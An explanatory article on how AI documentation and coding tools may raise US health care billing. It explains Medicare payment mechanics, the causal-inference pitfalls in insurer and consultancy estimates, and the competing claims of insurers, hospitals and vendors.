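# Estimating the economic harm caused by AI: from executive surveys to causal evidence, with health care as the example

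## What is being claimed about AI and health care costs, and what would show it?

American hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence to write up patient visits and choose billing codes. Insurers and their consultants say that these tools make the same care cost more. This is a causal claim, meaning that costs are higher than they would be without the tools. It may well be true, but most of the support for it comes from surveys of executives and from billing figures before and after a tool was introduced, and many other factors raise American medical bills at the same time.

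In June 2026, the consultancy PwC forecast that medical costs would rise in 2027 by 9% for employers' health plans and by 8.5% for plans that people buy themselves. According to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable*, PwC named as one of the largest drivers the AI software that providers (the hospitals and clinicians who deliver care) use to document care more thoroughly. The extra cost falls on payers, meaning the insurers, employers and government programmes that pay for care. PwC attributed little of it to patients using more services, and pointed instead to "changes in coded severity, case mix and paid amount per claim". PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) states more bluntly that providers' AI is already inflating medical spending. It reports on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held in January 2026 with health systems, insurers, technology companies,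 investors and federal officials.

### How a visit becomes a bill

After seeing a patient, a clinician writes a note. The clinician or a specialist coder on staff translates the note into standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services performed. The codes go onto a claim, the bill a provider sends an insurer. The insurer matches the codes to its payment rates, sometimes asks for the note or changes a code, and pays. Because the insurer did not observe the visit, its payment depends on what the provider recorded, which gives providers an incentive to record as much as they can.

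Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers more than 67 million mostly older Americans, is the easiest example because it publishes its rates. KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* (2025) explains how Medicare calculates them. The fee schedule covers more than 10,000 services and assigns each one relative value units (RVUs) for the clinician's work, the expense of running a practice, and malpractice insurance. Medicare adjusts these three components for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a "conversion factor", a dollar amount that it resets every year. It usually pays 80% of the result, and the patient pays 20%.

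An office visit with an established patient has a visit level from 1 to 5, and levels 4 and 5 are called high-intensity. A clinician can choose the level by time, where 20 to 29 minutes is a level 3 visit and 30 to 39 minutes is a level 4, or by the difficulty of the medical decisions. Difficulty depends on the problems the clinician dealt with, the data reviewed and the risk of the treatment, and a visit qualifies for a level if at least two of these three elements reach it.

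The software vendor JotPsych gives an example in its billing guide. A patient has one stable chronic illness and takes a prescription drug for it. Managing the prescription counts as moderate risk, but a single stable illness is a low-level problem and there is little data to review, so the visit is a level 3. If the clinician also manages the patient's insomnia and the note mentions it, the patient has two stable chronic illnesses, which count as a moderate problem. Two elements are now moderate, so the visit becomes a level 4. The American Urological Association (AUA) lists the following 2026 rates for the two levels.

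| Medicare, 2026, physician's own office | Level 3 (code 99213) | Level 4 (code 99214) |
|---|---|---|
| Work RVUs | 1.30 | 1.92 |
| Practice expense RVUs | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| Malpractice RVUs | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Total RVUs | 2.85 | 4.06 |
| Payment at $33.4009 per RVU | $95.19 | $135.61 |

One more line in the note raises the payment by $40.42, or 42%, and the patient pays about $8 of that. Private insurers negotiate their own rates, but the amounts are similar. For a level 3 visit, JotPsych quotes national averages of $101.25 at Cigna and $82.03 at Aetna.

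If the clinician managed the insomnia, level 4 is the correct code and a level 3 claim would have been too low. If the insomnia only came up in passing and software added it to the problem list, the claim is upcoding, which means billing a more severe or complex code than the patient's condition or care supports. Coding intensity is how severe or complex the billed codes make the same patients look, whether or not the codes are right. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, stress that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions and understate how hard a decision was, so coding intensity can rise without upcoding.

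Hospital payment works the same way, with larger sums. Medicare pays for most inpatient care by the stay and assigns each stay to a payment category called a diagnosis-related group (DRG). *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2024), from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counts 346 base groups. Most are split in two or three according to whether the patient also had a complication or a major complication, which makes 772 categories. Pneumonia is a typical case. Under the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, the current rulebook from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a simple pneumonia falls into DRG 195, one with a complication into DRG 194, and one with a major complication into DRG 193. Acute kidney injury counts as a complication. A pneumonia stay moves from DRG 195 to DRG 194 if the doctor writes "acute kidney injury", but stays in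 DRG 195 if the doctor writes only that a blood test for kidney function got worse, because the coder then has no diagnosis to code.

Each DRG has a weight, which Medicare multiplies by a base rate to set the hospital's payment. Since October 2026 the base rate has been $7,389, according to the Illinois hospital association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*. That includes $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital, before adjustments for local wages, teaching and other factors. A diagnosis that raises the weight by 0.3 therefore brings the hospital about $2,217 more.

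Some steps are far bigger, such as the one for a heart transplant or an implanted heart pump. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing table lists Medicare's fiscal 2026 weights for these procedures as 28.0239 with a major complication and 11.3318 without. At that year's base rates, the hospital received roughly $203,900 with the complication and $82,500 without it. Much of that gap pays for the care of sicker patients, since those with a major complication stayed 36 days on average and the others 14. Because the split has a legitimate purpose, it is hard to police.

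A third route is through Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays a fixed sum per member. The sum rises with the diagnoses on the member's record, so notes that record more diagnoses raise what taxpayers pay the plan. As Dai and colleagues point out, the clinic that wrote the notes gains only if its contract gives it a share.

### Where AI comes in

AI enters this chain in four places, and the first is the note. An AI scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note, sometimes with suggested billing codes. Vendors first sold scribes as relief for doctors who spent their evenings typing, and the tools do seem to reduce burnout. The sales pitch has since shifted toward revenue. Dai and colleagues report that Doximity began giving its scribe away to verified US physicians, which left rival vendors to compete on what their products do with the transcript, including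 how well the note supports higher-level codes. Ambience Healthcare advertised in July 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". PHTI cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted some AI documentation tool, and estimates the time saved at about two hours per physician per year. Because that saving is so small, extra revenue is an obvious way to justify the subscription.

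Coding software uses the finished note to propose diagnosis and service codes, and may flag a missing detail that would support a higher-paying code. Hospitals had simpler versions long before the current wave of AI, such as pop-up reminders in the electronic record to add a diagnosis. The alternative to an AI coding tool is therefore usually an older program or a human coder, and the tool's effect is the difference it makes compared with those.

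Insurers use their own tools. Some sort requests for prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before covering certain treatments. Others compare a doctor's visit levels with those of peers, or lower the level on a claim before paying it, which is called downcoding. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Medicare, which has historically not used prior authorization to control the use of care, is testing an AI-assisted version for a limited set of services at high risk of waste.

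The last group of tools is used to commit fraud and to detect it. A language model that can draft an honest note can also draft one for a visit that never took place, and investigators use software to search claims for improbable patterns. PHTI repeats a 2019 estimate that fraud and abuse cost US health care $59–84 billion a year, but that estimate was made before any of these language models were in clinics.

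### Prices, utilization and fraud

Spending is price times quantity, and AI could change either. The quantity of care, called utilization, includes visits, tests, prescriptions and hospital stays. Bob Kocher, a partner at the investment firm Venrock, told Axios that he expects AI to drive up both the amount of care and the billing codes assigned to it. Hossein Estiri of Harvard Medical School expects better-targeted care to lower costs by leaving fewer people sick.

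PwC's claim is mostly about price. Medicare's rate for a level 4 visit stays the same when a clinic installs a scribe, but a given visit is billed at a higher rate. For the payer, the effect is the same as a price rise: $135.61 for a conversation that used to cost $95.19. The argument depends on whether the conversation is still the same. A doctor who no longer has to type might use the freed attention to deal with the insomnia properly, in which case the payer has bought more care as well as a higher code.

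Fraud is a separate outcome because it involves deliberate deceit, which a claim does not record. A level 4 claim looks the same whether the clinician did more work, started documenting work they had always done, accepted a wrong suggestion from the software, or lied. To tell these apart, an investigator needs at least the visit note, and preferably a recording of the visit or the patient's account.

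### What it means for AI to have caused a rise

The causal effect of a tool is the difference between what happened to the providers who adopted it and what would have happened to them over the same period without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, because a clinic can't both use an AI scribe and go without one at the same time.

A rise in billing after a clinic adopts AI is not necessarily caused by the AI, as an invented example shows. A clinic sees 1,000 established Medicare patients a year, one visit each, and bills only levels 3 and 4. In 2025 it bills 500 visits at each level. On 1 January 2026 it starts using an AI scribe, and that year it bills 560 visits at level 4. Suppose that without the scribe the number would still have risen to 540, because its patients are getting older and have more health problems. The payment rates for both years are Medicare's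 actual rates, as listed in the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2026).

| | Level 3 visits | Level 4 visits | Medicare payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no scribe | 500 | 500 | $107,065 |
| 2026, with the scribe | 440 | 560 | $117,825 |
| 2026, without the scribe (counterfactual) | 460 | 540 | $117,017 |

A before-and-after comparison gives a rise of $10,760, or 10%. The effect of the scribe is $808. The other $9,952 would have come anyway: $8,335 because Medicare raised its office rates by 7–8% that year, and $1,617 because the patients were getting sicker. In symbols, if *Y*(1) is the clinic's payment with the scribe and *Y*(0) its payment without,

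*Y*(1) in 2026 − *Y*(0) in 2025 = [*Y*(1) in 2026 − *Y*(0) in 2026] + [*Y*(0) in 2026 − *Y*(0) in 2025].

The first bracket is the causal effect. The second is everything else that changed between the two years, and a before-and-after figure mixes them.

The mixture can even have the wrong sign. Medicare pays physicians less for visits in hospital-run clinics, and in 2026 it cut those fees by 9–10% for the same codes (AUA). If the invented clinic were in a hospital and had the same visit counts, its physicians' payments would fall from $78,760 to $72,598 after the scribe arrived, even though the scribe added $541 to what they would otherwise have earned. Offices face a smaller fee cut on 1 January 2027, when the conversion factor for most physicians falls to $32.63, mostly because a temporary increase from Congress runs out, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake,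 2026).

Correcting for Medicare's rates is easy because they are public, but the drift in visit levels is hard to correct for. PHTI cites figures from the scribe vendor Suki for one health system. After introducing the scribe, the system recorded 7% more level 4 visits and 5% more level 5 visits with established patients, and $1,004 more revenue per provider per month. PHTI also notes that high-level visits have been growing steadily for a decade, partly because patients are older and more complex. Some of the 7% increase would presumably have happened without Suki, but we can't tell how much from the vendor's comparison.

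Researchers have to estimate the missing figure, usually with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at clinics that adopted AI with the change at similar clinics that did not. Similar clinics are hard to find because hospitals without AI tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent, and their billing may already have been on a different trend. Even a good estimate of the rise in visit levels would establish only half of what PwC and the insurers say, which is that the same care costs more. To show that the care was the same, a study also needs evidence on how sick the patients were and what the clinicians did for them.

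## What do executive surveys and insurers' billing figures show?

The 9% forecast comes from PwC's *Medical cost trend*, published in June 2026. Researchers surveyed and interviewed actuaries at 27 American health plans. Actuaries forecast an insurer's costs so that it can set premiums. The plans cover more than 103 million people through employers and another 8 million who buy their own insurance. The researchers asked how fast costs had grown, how fast the actuaries expected them to grow in 2027 and what was driving the growth, then averaged the answers, giving more weight to plans with more members. At 9% growth, an employer's plan that costs $10,000 per member in 2026 would cost $10,900 in 2027 with the same benefits.

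Nearly 70% of respondents ranked providers' AI tools for documentation and coding among the top three "inflators", PwC's term for factors that raise costs, and roughly 20% ranked them first.

### What a ranking can tell

A ranking puts causes in order without giving their sizes. If an actuary lists AI third, AI might account for $200 of the extra $900 or for $10. PwC also ordered its final list by how far respondents expected each inflator to push costs above their historical trend, rather than by its total effect on costs. Suppose hospital wages add 4 percentage points to costs every year, including 2027, while AI tools added 0.1 points in 2026 and will add 0.6 in 2027. Wages would cause far more of the 2027 increase, but AI would rank first because only its contribution is above its historical trend.

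Glenn Hunzinger, who leads PwC's US health practice, told Healthcare Dive that AI affects the 9% rise, "albeit it's not the biggest piece", and put labour costs, supply costs and utilization ahead of it. Five days after the report came out, AJMC's *AI Billing, GLP-1s Among Forces Driving 9% Health Cost Spike* (2026) covered the same survey under the subheading "AI Is Now the Top-Ranked Cost Driver". The subheading describes the list correctly, but most readers will take it to mean that AI is the largest cause of the rise.

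The percentages are also coarse. If each plan gave one answer, nearly 70% is 18 or 19 plans, and the nearly 65% that ranked pressure from providers' prices in the top three is 17 plans. The first and second inflators are then only one or two plans apart.

Every respondent works for an insurer, and insurers negotiate with hospitals over payment and have to justify their premiums. That is no reason to think the actuaries are making up their answers. They see the bills and can tell that the amount paid per claim is rising faster than the number of claims. But a claim doesn't show whether the hospital used an AI tool, so actuaries who blame AI for the increase are inferring the cause.

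PwC supports the survey with an analysis of hospital claims from the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. But 16 of the 27 companies it thanks for taking part in the survey are Blue Cross or Blue Shield insurers, so both pieces of evidence come largely from the same insurers and the same bills.

Executives' public statements are the same kind of evidence. Roy and Sneha S K report that Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, described emergency patients with a fever who "all of a sudden all have sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection for which insurers pay much more. Paul Markovich, who runs the parent company of Blue Shield of California, told Axios that companies will take AI and ask, "How can I use this to further my self-interest?", though he expects it to eventually remove a lot of administrative cost. Vendors of the tools agree with insurers that AI raises revenue,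 and one says its scribe brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician per year. But a large figure helps vendors sell software, and insurers also gain from one, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### How far self-reports can miss

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has directly compared self-reports with measurements, though among software developers. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Random assignment should have made the two sets of tasks alike apart from the tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

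METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, when the tools were better. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. Developers who believed that AI saved them about a fifth of their time were wrong in early 2025 but may have been roughly right a year later, and they could not have detected the change from their own impressions.

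Actuaries have better data than memory, because an insurer records every payment. But they still have to estimate what the payments would have been without AI, just as the developers knew how long a task took but had to guess how long it would have taken otherwise. The follow-up study's problem is also coming to health care, because once nearly every hospital uses an AI tool, few will be left for comparison.

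### The March 2026 analysis of hospital stays

Insurers' claims data should be better evidence than opinion. The most detailed analysis comes from Blue Health Intelligence (BHI), the data analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that together cover about one in three Americans. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. They included only DRGs with more than one severity tier, and counted a stay as complex if its DRG indicated a complication or a major complication. They then compared the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex stays had grown most with the rest.

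| Share of stays coded as complex | April–June 2022 | October–December 2023 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth of hospitals with the most growth | 46.8% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Other hospitals | 51.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

The share rose by 13.1 percentage points in the first group and by 4.2 points in the second. PwC misreported the 13.1-point rise as a 13.1% increase that 10% of hospitals "drove". DHInsights reported that complex coding at those hospitals had increased by 59.8%, when it had increased to 59.8%.

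The analysts chose the few high-growth hospitals for their growth, and sorting by growth produces a gap whatever the cause. The concentration of growth in those hospitals therefore doesn't by itself show that something in particular happened there, although the brief treats it as a sign that something did. If hospitals' changes over the three years follow a bell curve, the average of the top tenth lies 1.95 standard deviations above the average of the rest. The gap here is 13.1 − 4.2 = 8.9 points, so a standard deviation of about 4.6 points would account for all of it. A spread of that size is ordinary. Chance alone gives the change between two quarters a standard deviation that large in a hospital with 240 of these stays per quarter, about half of them complex. The study included hospitals with as few as 500 admissions over the whole period, or about 42 per quarter, where chance produces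 much larger changes.

The top group's share rose in ten of the eleven quarters after the first, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Something probably changed at many of these hospitals. It could have been AI, a new records system, better-trained coders, a merger or a different mix of patients. The group also started 4.4 points below the others, so part of its growth was catching up, although it then went well past them.

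To connect the growth to AI, the analysts would need to know which hospitals used it and when they started, and the main comparison includes neither. The brief relies on timing instead, describing 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption and 2024 and 2025 as the years when early adopters deployed the tools. On that account, 7.4 of the 13.1 points of growth came before significant adoption.

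Adoption rates also pose a problem for the argument. Wennberg and colleagues cite a federal survey in which nearly 33% of US hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. If the adoption rate in their sample was similar, about two thirds of the hospitals using it were in the comparison group, even if every hospital in the top tenth used it.

BCBSA's public summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, also describes a review of hospitals that had publicly disclosed their use of AI, or whose vendors had. At one of them, a complexity rating rose by 6.7% after the hospital announced its switch to AI, against 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. Comparing the hospital with others in its state is the right approach, but this is only one hospital, and readers can't tell how the researchers chose it or whether its rating was already rising faster than the others'.

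### Where the dollar figures come from

Wennberg and colleagues put a cost on the shift by asking what insurers would have paid in 2024–25 if the mix of complex and other stays had stayed as it was in 2022–23. In symbols,

extra spending = *N* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*P*c − *P*n),

where *N* is the number of stays in the later period, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the complex shares before and after, and *P*c and *P*n are the average payments for complex and other stays. With invented numbers, take 1,000 stays, a share that goes from 50% to 54%, and payments of $20,000 and $14,000. The extra spending is 40 × $6,000 = $240,000.

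The method excludes price changes, which a simple before-and-after total would include. But it assumes the mix would have stayed the same without the new software. If sicker patients would have raised the share to 53% anyway, the software accounts for $60,000 of the $240,000. The brief's background section gives a reason to expect such a change, citing two studies that found rising severity in hospital billing from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019, well before generative AI reached hospitals.

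BHI's headline result is that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024 and that rising coding intensity caused about a fifth of that, or roughly 1.8 percentage points. It is a result about coding intensity, and the brief makes no estimate of how much of the 1.8 points is due to AI. (This 9% is a rise in hospital inpatient costs that has already happened. It is unrelated to PwC's 9%, which is a forecast for all care.)

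BCBSA made a bolder claim in its press release, saying that about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding practices nationwide". Neither figure appears in the brief, which covers only inpatient stays and so gives no method for the outpatient figure. On its website, BCBSA linked the outpatient figure only to "more aggressive coding practices", without mentioning AI. HFMA, the trade association for hospital finance staff, then dropped the "may" and told its readers that, according to the research, AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending.

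### Anaemia after childbirth

The best evidence in the March analysis concerns births. Women who bleed heavily during delivery can become anaemic, and recording acute anaemia from blood loss (code D62) can move the stay into a higher-paying DRG. Wennberg and colleagues compared how often hospitals recorded the code with how often they gave blood transfusions, which show up reliably in claims.

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
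|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the anaemia code grew by more than 30%: anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| The same hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Here, too, the analysts sorted hospitals by growth in the outcome, so we can learn little from the tripling of the code in the first row. The second row is more useful because they didn't sort on transfusions. If three times as many women had been bleeding dangerously, transfusions should have risen by far more than 0.4 points. More likely, hospitals began to record a condition they had previously left out, or one the patients didn't have.

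Finding out which requires reading the charts. One Blue plan did this at a single hospital system, where the code had gone from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Working with its own obstetrician, the plan found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. That is strong evidence of overbilling at that system. But the 20% figure can't be applied to other hospitals, because the system is one of the largest outliers in the country and the brief gives neither the number of charts nor the criteria. At the high-growth hospitals as a group, about half of the rise only brought them up to the rate other hospitals already had.

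The coding trade disputes the test. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* argues that BHI and the association misunderstand the rules for reporting an additional diagnosis. Those rules let a hospital report a condition that led to evaluation, tests, monitoring, a longer stay or treatment of any kind. Anaemia is therefore reportable without a transfusion if, for example, a woman's doctor rechecks her blood count and gives her iron. This is a good objection to treating every untransfused patient as overbilled, which the association's website comes close to doing when it calls the pattern "upcoding". It is a much weaker objection to the audit, which checked whether the patients had the condition at all.

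Even at the audited system, nobody has shown that AI suggested the code, and the older pop-up reminders could also have prompted it. The association's $22 million is therefore the cost of the extra anaemia codes, whether or not AI suggested them. The period it covers is also unclear, because the brief gives the sum for the whole three years and the website gives it for one.

### The $942 million

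The association published a second, larger estimate on 24 September 2026. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reported that more complex billing for hospital stays cost Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with billing at its 2023 level of complexity. Of that, $653 million came from secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the one that brought the patient in. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded acidosis (too much acid in the body) rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not.

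The counterfactual again assumes that nothing would have changed, this time from 2023. The case for blaming AI is that the rise came while more than 60% of hospital systems were starting to use AI coding tools, and that many of the added diagnoses are easy for software to spot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association wrote that secondary diagnoses can come from "single laboratory values". That fits anaemia and acidosis, but it fits partial intestinal blockage less well, because doctors diagnose blockages from scans and symptoms. Of the two bowel-surgery codes with published figures, the one for blockages rose more.

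The association's staff were more careful in interviews than in the release. Luke Chalker, its head of product and data science, said in the release that the mismatch suggested AI was finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients". He told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were "playing a role". In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. She allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with the help of technology more likely. Answering her question would require knowing which of the two hospitals had the technology, and the release names no hospitals or vendors.

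The Blue companies cover more than 100 million people, so $942 million comes to less than $5 per person per year, or about $7.60 if the real base was nearer the 62 million members behind the March brief. By comparison, a 9% rise adds $900 to a $10,000 plan. The estimate leaves out outpatient care, where the association thinks the larger cost lies, and it averages over hospitals that had no AI. Still, if the insurers' figure is even roughly right, AI coding in hospital stays explains very little of the increase that PwC's actuaries expect.

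### Six health systems and a change of rules

Trilliant Health, an analytics company, looked at office visits instead of hospital stays. It tracked the visit levels that six health systems billed from 2018 to 2024, with no comparison group. The data cover seven years rather than three, but the rules that set visit levels were rewritten during that time.

Until the end of 2020, clinicians chose a visit's billing level by the difficulty of their decisions and by how much history and physical examination the note contained. Time counted only if counselling took up more than half of the visit. From 1 January 2021, they could choose the level by the difficulty of their decisions alone, or by all the time they spent on the patient that day, including time spent on the note. A doctor who spends 20 minutes with an established patient and 12 minutes writing the note that afternoon has spent 32 minutes,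 which makes it a level 4 visit. Under the old rules, the 12 minutes would not have counted.

A study without a comparison group can easily mistake the effect of the new rules for an effect of software. Suppose that high-intensity visits made up 40% of the total from 2018 to 2020, that the new rules raised the share to 46% from 2021 on, and that all six systems introduced scribes in January 2023 that had no effect. The share averaged 42.4% in the five years before the scribes and 46% in the two years after, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show a rise of 3.6 points. Comparison clinics would have been subject to the same rule change at the same time, so subtracting their rise would have removed this error.

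Under the new rules, scribes can also lower the level of a visit. If a scribe cuts the 12 minutes of writing to 5, the visit takes 25 minutes and drops to level 3 when the doctor bills by time. Whether scribes raise or lower the level therefore depends partly on how the doctor chooses it, and a system-wide average combines both effects.

All of these studies except the September one also end too early. Providers and insurers at the Peterson institute's workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, especially in 2025 as scribes spread widely. But the institute's head, Caroline Pearson, told Axios there was not yet good data for 2025.

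### What hospitals and billing companies reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) rejects the whole argument. Its *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) calls the accusations "unsubstantiated" and attributes much of the growth in coding intensity to older and sicker patients. It says caring for these patients accounts for 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024. It also cites hospitals' case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index cannot settle a dispute about coding, because it is the average DRG weight of a hospital's stays and so rises when hospitals code more intensively, whether or not the patients have changed.

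Sicker patients may reasonably explain some of the 4.2-point rise at ordinary hospitals, but they are a poor explanation for one system's jump from 2.9% to 23.5% in one maternity diagnosis in two years. When the September figure came out, the AHA told CNBC that the analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools, and complained that insurers use their own automated systems to deny claims and pay them at lower levels. The complaint about insurers may be justified, but it has no bearing on whether the $942 million figure is right.

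Billing companies also argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. This would mean that AI does raise bills, but that the old bills were too low. Several people who don't sell the software think this is partly true. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that in many cases the diagnoses "are legitimate and weren't captured", while others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. Claims data can't separate better records from overbilling, so the chart audit is more useful than its small size suggests.

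The two sides disagree more about whether AI should raise coded severity than about whether it does. The size of the effect remains unmeasured because, apart from the single facility on the association's website, none of the three analyses compares hospitals known to use AI with similar hospitals known not to.

### How a researcher can use this material

The insurers' figures are more useful as a guide to what to test. If AI tools are responsible, anaemia, acidosis and sepsis codes should rise at hospitals soon after they adopt the tools and stay on trend elsewhere. Diagnoses that software could find just as easily but that don't affect payment should also rise if the tools simply make records more complete, but should rise less than the paid ones if hospitals set the tools up to look for revenue. An insurer that knew the adoption dates could run either test on the claims it already holds.

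The March brief partly supplies them. Wennberg and colleagues list public announcements that match vendors to health systems, including Abridge's scribe at Emory Healthcare and UPMC, Microsoft's at WellSpan Health and Tampa General Hospital, and SmarterDx's coding software at McLaren Health Care. Each needs checking, because an announcement may come months before most doctors have the tool. John Muir Health, for example, started with Ambience's scribe in 2023 and only later extended it to the whole organization. Cedars-Sinai is listed because it invested in a coding company, and Yale Medicine because it took part in another's funding round. Neither entry includes a date when the organization began using a tool.

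## Which effect should be estimated, and when is it a harm?

Two studies can both find that an AI tool raised spending by 10% and describe quite different events. To tell them apart, a researcher can split spending into three factors:

spending per patient = services per patient × RVUs per service × dollars per RVU.

The middle factor is coded intensity, measured here as RVUs per visit. In a hypothetical clinic, each patient makes two visits a year, half of the visits are level 3 and half are level 4, and the insurer and patient together pay $40 per RVU. With Medicare's 2026 weights, the average visit has 3.455 RVUs. A 10% rise in visits per patient, RVUs per visit, or payment per RVU raises annual spending per patient by $27.64.

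| | Visits per patient | RVUs per visit | Dollars per RVU | Spending per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 3.455 | $40 | $276.40 |
| Higher price | 2.0 | 3.455 | $44 | $304.04 |
| More visits | 2.2 | 3.455 | $40 | $304.04 |
| Higher coded intensity | 2.0 | 3.801 | $40 | $304.04 |

If the price rose, patients got the same care and the clinic got better terms from the insurer, which a scribe has no obvious way of securing. If visits rose, one patient in five had one extra visit, and the clinic's staff worked longer. If coded intensity rose, the number of visits stayed the same but about 79% of them are now coded as level 4, whether or not clinicians did more work.

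A jump from 50% to 79% would be extreme. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, reports increases of 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 for new ones at the six health systems Trilliant studied. At the invented clinic, an increase of 7 to 12 points would raise spending by 2.5% to 4.2%, even if the scribes caused all of it.

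Usually several factors change at once. Because they multiply to give total spending, their logarithms add, so running the same comparison on the logarithm of each factor gives three estimates that sum to the effect on the logarithm of total spending. Without this split, "price" is ambiguous. The Health Care Cost Institute's *Emergency room spending, price, and use trends, 2012–2021* reports that the average price of an emergency visit rose by 73%, but that average combines higher rates at each visit level with more visits at the high levels. Vivian Ho and colleagues separated the two in more than 3 million emergency visits covered by Blue Cross Blue Shield plans. Price was the largest source of growth in four of the five states they studied, according to Rice University's *Price increases to blame for rising hospital emergency room costs*. The share they attributed to upcoding ranged from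 7.9% in Ohio to 48.9% in Massachusetts, according to Becker's *What Blue Cross Blue Shield data reveals about emergency room upcoding*. The study covers 2012 to 2019, before AI scribes.

### The offer, the use and the whole market

Suppose a health system picks 100 of its 200 clinicians at random and offers them an AI scribe, and 40 of them use it. A year later, billing per visit has risen by $2 more in the offered group than in the other group. That $2 is the effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. The effect of using the scribe is $2 ÷ 0.4 = $5, provided that the offer had no effect on the 60 clinicians who didn't use it. If the launch included a billing course for all 100 that also raised billing, dividing by 0.4 overstates the scribe's effect.

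Comparing the 40 users with the 60 others would be simpler but less reliable, because clinicians who volunteer for a scribe may have been furthest behind on their notes, and their billing might have changed without it.

A health system deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs to know the effect of offering the tool, since it will pay for some licences that nobody uses, while a clinician wants to know the effect of using it. Most studies that use claims data can estimate only the effect of the offer, because researchers know when a hospital announced a tool but not which doctors opened it. That estimate will tend to grow as more of the staff use the tool, even if the effect on each user stays the same.

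PwC and the insurers are talking about the aggregate effect on a whole market or country, which also includes how everyone else responds. Insurers may downcode more claims or offer lower rates, and patients may move between clinics. Medicare's rules include an automatic response, because they base a DRG's weight on the average resources used by patients in that DRG. If hospitals with AI move milder cases into a high-paying DRG, the average falls and the weight eventually falls too, including for hospitals that never bought the software. Suppose adopters gain $100 per stay, the others lose $20, and each group treats half the patients. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of $120 per stay, but average spending has risen by only $40.

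### Transfers and resource costs

When a clinic bills a level 4 visit instead of a level 3 for the same conversation, Medicare and the patient together pay the clinic $40.42 more. Economists call this a transfer, because the money changes hands without using more staff time or supplies. An extra visit uses time that a nurse and a doctor could have spent on someone else. Both can be equally expensive for an insurer, but only the extra visit has a large resource cost, meaning the value of what it uses up.

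Making these transfers costs money, though. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota says a scribe costs $300–500 per user per month. At Medicare's rates, a clinician can cover that by billing 8 to 13 visits a month at level 4 instead of level 3. Insurers then pay staff to contest the codes, and clinics pay staff to appeal. If the care hasn't changed, society loses what is spent on the software and this paperwork, which could be far less than the amount transferred.

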